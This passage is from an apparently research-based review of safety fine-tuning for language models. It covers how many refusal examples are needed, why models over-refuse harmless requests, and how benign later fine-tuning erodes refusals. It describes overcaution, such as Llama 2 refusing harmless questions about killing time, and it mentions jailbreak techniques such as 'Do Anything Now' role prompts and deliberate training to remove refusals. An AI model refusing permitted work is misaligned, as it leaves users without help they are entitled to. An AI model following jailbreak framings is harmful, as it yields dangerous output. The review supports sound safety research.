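| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 10.1% |

Less is Safer had the best combined score in the study because models trained on it refused fewer harmless requests. But models trained on a random 2,400 examples from either TRIDENT collection had a lower rate of unsafe answers.

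The random samples are better evidence of how many examples a model needs. Adding the remaining 16,600 or so TRIDENT-Edge examples lowered the rate by only 0.3 points in the Llama model. Adding nearly 260,000 more WildJailbreak examples lowered it by 7 points in Llama and by 0.1 in Qwen. The researchers trained on every collection with the same settings, which they had tuned for a small set, so the large collections might have done better with settings tuned for them. They also used WildJailbreak without the general instructions that its makers had mixed in.

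The effect of safety data depends on training settings as well as the number of examples, because the settings determine how much each example changes the model. The researchers compared selection methods at a learning rate (the size of each training update) of one millionth, so that differences between the selected sets would show. With the best 1,200 TRIDENT-Core examples, the average rate over the six sets was 8.9%. With 2,400 random examples from the same collection and ten times the learning rate, it was 3.1%. Doubling the data may explain some of that gap, but the learning rate probably matters too, and studies that report only the number of examples leave it out.

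### Public safety data that did not help

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), the paper that introduced WildJailbreak, reports training experiments on the Llama 2 7B base model. The researchers started with Tulu 2, a set of about 300,000 general instructions that contains some refusals. In many of these, the response began by refusing and then did what the user asked. The researchers removed the refusals with a keyword filter and added different kinds of safety data in their place.

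| Training data | Harmful answers, direct requests (HarmBench) | Harmful answers, disguised requests (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 as published | 20.8% | 60.4% |
| Tulu 2 without refusals | 59.1% | 71.0% |
| The same, plus older public safety data | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| The same, plus WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| The same, plus only its direct requests | 1.9% | 57.5% |
| The same, plus only its disguised requests | 20.8% | 2.5% |

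The second to sixth rows all start from Tulu 2 without refusals. Removing the refusals nearly tripled the rate of harmful answers to direct requests, so even flawed, incidental safety data had given a good deal of protection. Adding the older public safety data did not restore it. The rate went from 59.1% to 66.0%, or from 94 to 105 harmful answers on the 159 direct requests in HarmBench's standard set, a difference that chance could explain. The older data may not have made the model worse, but it clearly did not protect it as WildJailbreak did.

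The older data came mostly from HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF, two collections in which people compared pairs of responses and marked the better one. The researchers suspect that it failed because it came from these comparisons. The better of two responses can still be evasive or harmful, but ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in it because the loss doesn't include the rejected response. The WildJailbreak refusals, which GPT-3.5 wrote, are examples of the answer a developer wants.

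The researchers did not test this explanation by keeping the older requests and replacing the responses. But Bianchi and colleagues had done something similar when they paired Anthropic's red-team requests with new responses, and a few hundred of those pairs substantially reduced harm. The older data helped with one kind of request, "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules. The rate of harmful answers to these prompts fell from 66.0% to 27.3%, but the added data included prompts of the same kind.

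### From 2,000 examples to 60,000

Training on direct requests alone made Llama 2 very safe on direct requests, but it still gave harmful answers to 57.5% of disguised ones, compared with 71.0% without any safety data. Training on disguised requests carried over better, reducing harmful answers to direct requests from 59.1% to 20.8%. This is probably because a disguised request still contains the harmful aim, so a model that learns to refuse it must learn something about that aim, while direct requests don't teach a model to recognize a harmful aim when it is disguised.

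The researchers also varied the amount of WildJailbreak data, this time mixing it with 150,000 general instructions to save computing. They scored each model by averaging the share of harmful requests that got no harmful answer and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. A model that complied with everything would score 50%.

Adding 2,000 safety examples made the model markedly safer, though they were 1.3% of the mixture, a smaller share than the 2.4% that 500 examples made up in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment. This result partly answers a question that experiment left open, whether a small number of safety examples still works among far more general instructions. Passing 95% on the combined score, however, took up to 60,000 examples.

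The two figures differ largely because a model can score 95% only if it refuses both direct and disguised harmful requests and still answers harmless requests of both sorts, with its error rates on harmful and harmless requests adding up to less than ten points. WildJailbreak contains all four kinds of request, and almost half of it is harmless, so many of the 60,000 examples are not refusals. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a developer needs that many examples to stop a model from answering plainly worded harmful requests.

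### Intentions and facts

A second estimate of 60,000 comes from models that were already fairly safe. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, started with the released chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B and mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses. For a request $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

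$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\tau$ is a constant and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, DPO therefore uses the comparison itself, so a preferred response that is merely better than its rival does less damage as a training example.

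The table shows the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B on three sets of requests, with its average score on general benchmarks in the last row.

| Test | Before | 20,000 examples | 60,000 examples | 14,000 selected, modified DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 4.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Selected WildChat requests | 19.4% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Bal-Safe | 46.2% | 29.1% | 22.4% | 9.8% |
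| General ability | 67.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 67.9 |

On Bal-Safe, a set of 10,000 hard requests from a search app, the first 20,000 safety examples lowered the rate of harmful responses by 0.086 percentage points per hundred examples, and the next 40,000 lowered it by 0.017 points per hundred. Both figures are far below the 0.44 of the Less is Safer curve, although the starting rate on Bal-Safe was 46%. Those 40,000 examples also lowered the model's general ability by more than seven points.

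To explain why so much data had so little effect, Tan and colleagues distinguished requests with a harmful intention from those that are dangerous because of a fact. For example, acetaminophen (paracetamol) is a common painkiller, while acetomorphine is heroin. A model that doesn't know this can't tell which of two similar questions about these drugs is dangerous, however well it has learned to refuse.

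Safety levelled off at about 3,000 examples of harmful intentions, but it was still rising after the team had added many times that number of examples of dangerous facts. They concluded that 3,000 of the first kind and 10,000 of the second, 13,000 in all, could replace the 60,000. Another 1,000 examples that combined both kinds helped a little more and brought the total to the 14,000 in the table. The table doesn't isolate the effect of this selection, though, because the team also changed the loss so that training ignored the less important parts of a response, based on ratings from human annotators.

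Even after training on the selected data, the Qwen model gave safe answers to only 73% of the fact-based requests. That rose to 90% when the team let it look up reference material and check its own answer. The model had lacked information, and a few thousand refusals are a poor way to supply it. Some of what Bal-Safe counts as harmful, such as negative information about political leaders, also depends on one company's rules. Pretraining gives a model little reason to treat such content as dangerous, so it has to learn those rules case by case.

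### Gains that grow with the logarithm

A 2026 experiment points the other way, towards very small numbers. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, wanted answers that are safe and still useful, such as a reply to someone who asks how to dump factory waste unnoticed that explains the danger and suggests cheaper legal treatment. They first trained several low-rank corrections to Mistral 7B, each on harmful answers about one subject. They then froze these corrections and trained only a router, a small component in each layer that decides which of them to use for each token. With the router, a layer computes

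$$h = Wx + \sum_{i \in R} w_i B_i A_i x$$

where $R$ contains the two corrections that the router scores highest for the input $x$, and $w_i$ are the weights it gives them. The router's training data consisted of 800 safe and useful answers from GPT-4, 200 for each of four subjects.

With only 20 answers per subject, the model was as safe as RealSafe-R1, a reasoning model that other researchers had trained for safety. It took 100 per subject to match that model's usefulness. The gains grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, which means

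$$h(n) \approx a - b\log n, \qquad h(n)-h(n+k) \approx b\log\frac{n+k}{n} \approx \frac{bk}{n}$$

with the last step valid when $k$ is small compared with $n$. Under this rule every doubling brings the same gain, so going from 100 examples to 200 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The value of one more example shrinks in proportion to the number already there.

The rule can only hold over a limited range, since with enough examples it would give a rate below zero. The gain per doubling was already shrinking in the Less is Safer curve, where going from 600 to 1,200 examples lowered the rate by 1.9 points and going from 800 to 1,600 lowered it by 1.15.

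Hashemzadeh and colleagues also trained Mistral in other ways. The table gives averages over the same four subjects, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| What the researchers trained | Safe answers | Usefulness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 5.4 |
| The whole model, on 800 safe answers | 16% | 1.7 |
| The whole model, on 8,000 safe answers | 74% | 6.5 |
| Corrections and router, both on 800 safe answers | 73% | 7.6 |
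| Corrections on harmful answers, router on 800 safe ones | 84% | 7.5 |
| Router only, on 800 safe answers, with random corrections | 81% | 1.1 |

The same 800 answers left the model at 16% under one method and brought it to 73% or more under others. The usefulness scores help explain the failure. After ordinary fine-tuning on 800 answers, the model mostly wrote irrelevant text, and the researchers think the narrow data had damaged its ability to follow instructions. Kim and Kim needed only 256 refusals to make a Mistral base model decline nearly all direct requests, but they mixed those refusals with 1,024 general pairs. The jump between 800 and 8,000 in this table is therefore weak evidence about how many examples it takes to teach a model to refuse.

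It is better evidence that useful safe answers are harder to teach than refusals. When the team replaced all the harmful answers with one fixed refusal and trained the corrections on that, the model gave safe answers 98% to 100% of the time, but it refused nearly everything. Useful answers were also hard to obtain, because GPT-4 refused about three times in four and the team had to keep asking. The figure of 800 also excludes the data for the corrections, which came to more than 10,000 harmful answers for each subject.

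The published numbers can therefore all be right for their different purposes. A thousand examples can be plenty for teaching a model to refuse direct requests when the base model already recognises the harm and only has to learn how to respond. Disguised requests require more varied examples, and recognising dangerous facts or applying company rules requires knowledge that refusals barely convey. Chat models that already refuse the easy cases have only the hard ones left to learn, so each new example improves them less. A method that trains only a few parts of a model on top of other data will need fewer safe answers than one that has to teach everything through them.

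### The same thousand examples in seven models

Isolating the effect of the starting model requires training several models on the same examples. STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models, allows this comparison. Its creators had a larger model reason through each request using a safety policy, then had a language model pick the best 1,000 examples. Lee and colleagues retrained all the models they tested, DeepSeek's distilled models and Alibaba's Qwen3, on STAR-1 to compare it with their own method.

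| Model | HarmBench, before → after | StrongREJECT, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 67% → 63% | 82% → 77% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 57% → 53% | 64% → 48% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 52% → 21% | 54% → 4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 68% → 57% | 66% → 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 53% → 37% | 36% → 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 38% → 34% | 8% → 6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35% → 24% | 4% → 1% |

The baseline predicted the improvement poorly. The smallest distilled model had the most room to improve on StrongREJECT but gained only 5 points, while the 8-billion-parameter one gained 50 from a much lower baseline. On HarmBench, Qwen3 8B gained more than twice as much as the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, although its baseline was about half as high. A high baseline leaves more room for the rate to fall, but whether a small set of examples will lower it also depends on what the model can already do.

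Size may be part of the explanation, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters may recognise fewer harmful requests or learn less from another model's reasoning. But the distilled model with 7 billion parameters also gained little, and it is almost as large as the 8-billion-parameter model that gained most. DeepSeek built the largest model on Llama 3.1 and the other two on Qwen models specialised for mathematics, whose pretraining may have given them less relevant knowledge. With only three distilled models to compare, this is only a plausible guess.

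The training method also affected the results. SafeKey, a later approach, uses the same 1,000 examples but adds a component that strengthens safety signals inside the model. Compared with plain training on STAR-1, it lowered the StrongREJECT rate from 48% to 34% for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model but raised it from 4% to 12% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

Safety examples for reasoning models usually work better when they include the reasoning. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from their own refusals, an average of three harmfulness rates and one over-refusal rate rose from 29.5% to 44.4% for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model and from 19.1% to 33.7% for the 8-billion-parameter one. But for the smallest Qwen3 model, the average fell slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%.

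Adding safety data can even make a model more harmful. SafeChain is a dataset of reasoning and answers that DeepSeek's large R1 model wrote and a safety classifier approved. After training on it, Qwen3 8B gave harmful answers to 39% of StrongREJECT requests, up from 4%. Lee and colleagues' own method, in which the model writes its refusals after a hint, used the same collection of requests and cut the rate to 0.3%.

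SafeChain's filtering may be part of the problem. SafeChain sampled five answers to each request and kept the request only if the classifier judged all five safe. If a model answers a request safely with probability $\alpha$, the request survives with probability $\alpha^5$. That is 59% when $\alpha$ is 0.9 but only 3% when $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the filter removes most of the requests that the model often answers unsafely. Lee and colleagues applied the same filter to answers that Qwen3 8B had written without the hint. Training on what was left did not make the model safer. The average of the four rates went from 19.6% to 21.3%, compared with 4.5% for the version with hints.

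## Harmless requests refused by mistake, and safety lost in later training

A model with a low harmfulness rate may also refuse many harmless requests, and it may become harmful again when someone trains it further on ordinary tasks. Testing the model only once, with only harmful requests, reveals neither problem.

### Reacting to alarming words

LLaMA's over-refusal in the Alpaca experiment suggests that a small safety set can teach a model to refuse requests because they contain words such as "kill" or "steal". If every training request containing such a word is paired with a refusal, refusing based on the word fits the data as well as judging the request's aim. Only a counterexample, such as a question about killing weeds answered with gardening advice, gives refusing based on the word a higher loss.

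Chat models from 2023 behaved as if they had learned the word rule. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of XSTest's 250 harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a video game, including one about killing someone in *Call of Duty*. When asked how to kill time at an airport, it first declined to suggest anything harmful, then listed ways to pass the time, so the refusal can't have come from misunderstanding the phrase.

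Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model was a tenth of the size of Llama 2 but refused almost none of the harmless questions, so over-refusal was not simply a result of low ability. It also complied with most of the unsafe questions. Röttger and colleagues could not check whether Llama 2's safety data had taught it the word rule, because Meta had not published that data.

### Refusals without the apology

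Kim and Kim could test such an explanation because they controlled the training data. In their September 2026 study, they trained four base models on the versions of their 256 safe responses described earlier, including the refusal sentence with reasons, the refusal sentence alone and the reasons alone. They also rewrote the reasons in two ways. One version named the requested action ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), and the other referred only to "this kind of behavior".

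The table shows the share of XSTest's harmless questions that each model answered. The judge counted evasive answers as refusals, and its labels agreed well with human ones (a kappa of 0.81).

| Safe responses in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and reasons | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
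| Reasons only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Reasons only, generic | 66% | 69% | 60% | 60% |
| Reasons only, naming the action | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |

Removing the refusal sentence from the training responses let every model answer many more harmless questions, and naming the action in the reasons helped further. The models also became slightly more likely to comply with direct harmful requests. They complied with 0% to 3% of these after training on full responses, and with 2% to 8% after training on reasons that named the action. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the ranges were 0% to 2% and 0% to 5%. On four harder tests, which include disguised requests, Llama and Mistral did about as well with reasons alone as with full responses.

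The refusal sentence seems to cause trouble partly because its wording hardly varies. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of the reasons, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless questions, down from 71%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Replacing the standard refusal sentence with 15 differently worded ones raised the figure from 39% to 55%. When 256 different requests all lead to the same opening, the model can predict it from alarming vocabulary, one of the few things those requests have in common. The model has to use more of the request to predict an opening such as "Counterfeiting money".

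Length does not explain the result. When the reasons were cut to a single sentence, they averaged 98 characters, compared with 89 for the refusal sentences. All four models trained on these shortened reasons still answered substantially more harmless questions than when trained on refusal sentences alone.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim tested the word rule directly. They trained a separate Llama model for each of five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot). In each model's training data, the refusal sentence appeared only in the roughly 51 responses to requests containing the chosen word, and all other responses gave only reasons. They then asked 50 harmless questions containing each word.

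| Word in the question | No refusal sentences in training | Refusal sentences tied to this word | Refusal sentences tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

The percentages are again the share of harmless questions that the model answered. With 50 questions per word, a gap of six points is three answers and could easily be chance. But for each of the five words, the model with refusal sentences tied to that word answered the fewest questions. If the choice of word made no difference, the chance of this would be about $(1/5)^5$, or 1 in 3,125. There was also a more general effect on the questions about money, where tying refusals to any of the other words lowered the rate from 60% to 42%.

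Changing the examples in a prompt, without any training, had a similar effect. The Llama base model answered 52% of the harmless questions when the prompt contained two sample safe responses with refusal sentences, and 81% when the sample responses gave only reasons.

### Adding harmless requests in disguise

A more direct remedy is to supply the missing counterexamples. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) did this for disguised requests in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, starting with two Llama chat models that Meta had already trained for safety. They gave each model 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, sampled 64 answers to each request, and used a vote of three classifiers to label each answer as harmful or not. The share of harmful answers measured how hard a request was for that model.

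They kept the requests that got at least one harmful answer and at least one safe one, and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers for training. For Llama 3 8B, this left 2,388 requests. They trained the model on either the hardest half or a random half. In further runs, they alternated these requests with an equal number of harmless ones with similar role-play or hypothetical framing, each paired with an answer in which the model had helped.

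| Training of Llama 3 8B | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless disguised requests refused, WildJailbreak | The same, WildGuardMix | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
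| Random half and harmless look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Training only on harmful requests taught the model to refuse almost any request that looked like a disguised harmful one. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data cut mistaken refusals from 74–84% to 30–51%, but harmful answers rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in one case and from 3.1% to 7.9% in the other. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, mistaken refusals fell from 90–94% to 52–72%.

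The mixed training leads to fewer mistaken refusals but more harmful answers, although Gupta and colleagues call it strictly better. If harmful and harmless disguised requests were equally common, adding the look-alikes would prevent 10 to 12 mistaken refusals for every extra harmful answer. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on what the harmful answer would enable someone to do.

The mixed training looks less impressive when compared with the original model. It still raised refusals of harmless disguised requests by 8 to 31 points. On WildGuardMix's own harmful requests, the original model's rate was already low at 3.2%, compared with 2.9% and 4.4% for the mixed models.

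The study did not mix the harmful requests with plain harmless ones, so it can't show whether look-alikes work better than other answered requests. The Alpaca experiment suggests that they do, because its many ordinary instructions did not prevent over-refusal. When mixed with look-alikes, the hardest requests made the model safer than random ones did, but they also made it refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. Choosing examples only by how often a model fails on them can therefore make over-refusal worse.

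### Why harmless training can undo refusals

Someone can remove a model's refusals on purpose through further training, but developers who mean no harm can also lose them by accident. Suppose a company takes a safe model and trains it on customer-service conversations. The loss now includes no harmful requests, so the training does nothing to preserve the refusals. If the training changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the loss on the old safety examples changes by about

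$$\nabla L_{\text{safe}}\cdot\Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $\nabla L_{\text{safe}}$ is the slope of that loss and $H$ its curvature. Just after successful safety training the slope is close to zero, so the second term matters most. It grows with the square of the change, which means that doubling the change can do four times the damage.

Nearly all the answers in the new training data open by complying, so the training tends to make such openings more likely in general, including after harmful requests. Suppose each batch of harmless data lowers the log-odds of a refusal by 1.5. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests would then refuse 81% after one batch, 49% after two, 17% after three and 4% after four. The refusal rate falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again when few refusals are left.

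Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found a curve of this shape in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026). They trained a base model on 9,000 benign instructions and 1,000 harmful ones with safe answers, then continued training on 1,000 to 10,000 Alpaca examples. Safety stayed relatively stable with the smallest amounts. Harmfulness rose fastest in an intermediate range and then levelled off. The steady-batch calculation is only one possible explanation, since the runs with more data also had more updates.

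The team also compared three ways of writing the 1,000 safe answers: fixed refusal sentences, a chat model's usual responses, and responses from a chat model told to analyse why the request was harmful and respond accordingly. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that got an answer scoring 3 or more on a five-point harm scale.

| Base model | Safe answers | After safety training | After 10,000 Alpaca examples | Rise in points |
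|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Usual responses | 46.5% | 63.8% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% | 30 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 63 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Usual responses | 18.3% | 73.2% | 55 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% | 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38 |
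| Llama 3 8B | Usual responses | 37.7% | 68.7% | 31 |
| Llama 3 8B | Explanations | 35.1% | 60.6% | 26 |

All nine models became much more harmful after training on the Alpaca data, though that data was harmless. The models trained on explanations were the least harmful both before and after. That makes explanations the best choice of the three, but it is weaker evidence that the safety they give lasts longer, because harmfulness rose least with explanations only in Llama. Measuring the rises in log-odds gives the same ranking.

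Many of these models were not very safe to begin with. Kim and Kim used a quarter as many safety examples, and their models complied with at most 5% of AdvBench requests after training on refusal sentences alone. The judges and training settings differed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some of the safety training in the retention study had only a weak effect. The effects of stronger safety training might have lasted longer.

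Later training on data unlike Alpaca can also make a model less safe. After training on 7,473 school mathematics problems, the Llama model taught with fixed refusals refused 16% of AdvBench requests, down from 61%, and the one taught with explanations refused 34%, down from 68%. Even training on a model's own harmless answers can make it somewhat less safe. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,200 of its own harmless answers as a control, and its rate of harmful answers to clearly harmful test requests rose from 1.1% to 6.8%.

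The share of safety examples in the original mixture also matters. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues kept the number of safety examples at 1,000 and raised their share from 10% to 80% by using fewer harmless instructions. Larger shares improved safety more after later training than before it, but made the models worse at ordinary instructions. In the Alpaca experiment, the number and share of safety examples always rose together. This experiment only partly separates their effects, because the models with larger shares also had less training overall.

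### Adding safety examples to the later training

Developers can include some safety examples in the new data, and several teams have studied which ones work best. Pham and colleagues first tested each kind of example in the safety set separately, 50 examples at a time, from refusals of harmful requests to help with harmless ones. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm most. The team then compared refusals chosen evenly across categories of harm with examples picked at random from the same safety set. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to SALAD-Bench requests that use attack techniques, after training Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca pairs plus the safety examples.

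| Safety examples | Chosen at random | Refusals spread across categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helped most when there were few examples. A selected set of 150 did about as well as 200 random examples would have, based on linear interpolation between the random results for 150 and 250. With 500 examples, the difference was less than a point. The paper's abstract reports a 41% cut in harmfulness from 0.05% extra data. That cut matches the result for 100 examples picked by a related method, but 100 is 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%.

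These runs appear to have used the base version of Llama 2 7B. If so, they tested teaching safety during instruction tuning rather than preserving it. In a smaller comparison using 100 random safety examples, the chat version of Llama 3 had an average harm score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the base version scored 1.80. Earlier safety training seems to make a few safety examples more effective, although the comparison lacks scores for the same models without safety examples.

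Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, argue that the most useful example is one the current model gets wrong. They divided harmful requests into those a chat model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired every request with the same refusal. In all three models tested, training on the requests the model had answered unsafely led to fewer harmful answers than training on those it had refused. Since the responses were identical, only the requests can explain the difference.

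This is probably because training barely changes a model on tokens it already predicts with near certainty, so an example of a request it already refuses adds almost nothing. The example can still protect the model later in training, because it will again train the model to refuse if the probability of refusing begins to fall.

To rank examples more finely, the team used the model's activations. From 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers, they computed an average point for each kind of response at every layer, $C_r$ and $C_c$. For a request and response $d$ with activations $h(d)$, the refusal score at one layer is

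$$s(d) = \cos(h(d), C_r) - \cos(h(d), C_c)$$

They calculated this for the safe response in the dataset and for the model's own response, averaged it over all layers, and chose the examples with the largest gap between the two. They considered only refusals of harmful requests. The later training covered one of seven tasks, such as mathematics, medical questions or programming, and about 1% of its data was safety examples. The table shows harmful answers averaged over the seven tasks and three tests.

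| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, refusals spread across categories | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, refusals spread across categories | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
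| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

The paper's headline result is that Llama's rate fell from 59.2% with random BeaverTails examples to 13.7% with examples chosen by DataRx. The fairer comparison is with the 20.2% rate without safety data, because adding random BeaverTails examples made the model far more harmful. BeaverTails contains many responses that are not refusals, so random picks may have taught the models to answer requests they would otherwise have declined. Switching from random BeaverTails examples to random Aegis ones cut Llama's rate by 52 points, and using DataRx to select the Aegis examples cut it by another 3. A developer would therefore gain more from checking the quality of a safety dataset than from ranking the examples in a good one.

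The protection also varied by task. With DataRx and Aegis, Llama gave harmful answers 0.6% of the time after training on a common-sense test but 15% of the time after training on programming. Raising the learning rate tenfold worsened the loss of safety in all three models on most tasks. It also generally improved accuracy on the new task, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may unknowingly choose the riskier setting.

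These defences can bring back mistaken refusals of harmless requests. When the team varied the amount of safety data in mathematics training, mixtures that lowered harmfulness generally also raised refusals on XSTest. Neither defence included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, although Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that including them would help.

### Whether cheap learning and easy loss have one cause

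If safety training mainly changes the first words of an answer, a few examples may be enough to make that change, and a little ordinary training enough to reverse it. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues propose a version of this idea, arguing that fixed refusals have little connection to the rest of what a model has learned and so are easy both to teach and to overwrite.

In one test, a model was trained to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence about something unrelated. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 updates, and also gave them in response to new harmful requests. Quick learning therefore doesn't require an existing habit of refusing. It may be enough that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones and has only one sentence to learn.

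They also measured how surprising each kind of answer was to the original base model. Their measure is perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|a|}\log p_{\text{base}}(a \mid x)\right)$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in answer $a$ to request $x$. Within each of the three base models, higher perplexity went with a larger loss of safety, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. Across all the models together, the correlation was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Perplexity also varied along with the length and content of the answers, so it may not be what made the difference.

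Safety taught with much more data was also easily lost. The team used direct preference optimization to train a Mistral chat model on up to 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its harmfulness rate on AdvBench was 0.06% after this training, but rose to 75.4% after further training on the Alpaca examples. Both losses could still have the same cause, because even 10,000 pairs may change little more than the opening of an answer.

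Another experiment used four rules to choose the preferred responses for an Alpaca-tuned model. The four resulting models were about equally safe, with harmfulness rates between 11.9% and 14.8%. After further training, the rates were between 58.6% and 65.8%. The highest was for the rule that chose the responses the model was least likely to generate, as the theory predicts. But the final rates differed by only 7 points, while every model's rate rose by at least 43, so most of the loss of safety came from something the four models had in common. The later training data is an obvious candidate.

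Models may therefore need few examples to learn safety because base models already recognise many harmful requests, but lose it easily for a different reason, which is that later data contains almost nothing but compliance. One way to test this would be to teach a model a harmless habit with the same number of examples, such as ending every answer about the weather with a set phrase, and then train it on data that never mentions the weather. If the habit faded as fast as refusals do, the small number of examples or the narrowness of the response would be a likely cause of the fading. If the habit lasted, the constant examples of compliance would be the more likely cause.

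A second test would train two models to the same harmfulness rate, one with a few hundred safety examples and the other with many thousands. Researchers would measure how far each had moved from its base model, then give both the same later training. If the cause is shared, the model with the smaller or shallower change should lose its safety sooner. Researchers could also check whether the later training reverses the same internal changes that the safety examples made. In *Safety at One Shot*, training on a single refusal restored the safety of damaged chat models, which suggests that they could still recognise harmful requests. But that damage came from training on harmful answers, and training on harmless data may change different parts of the network.
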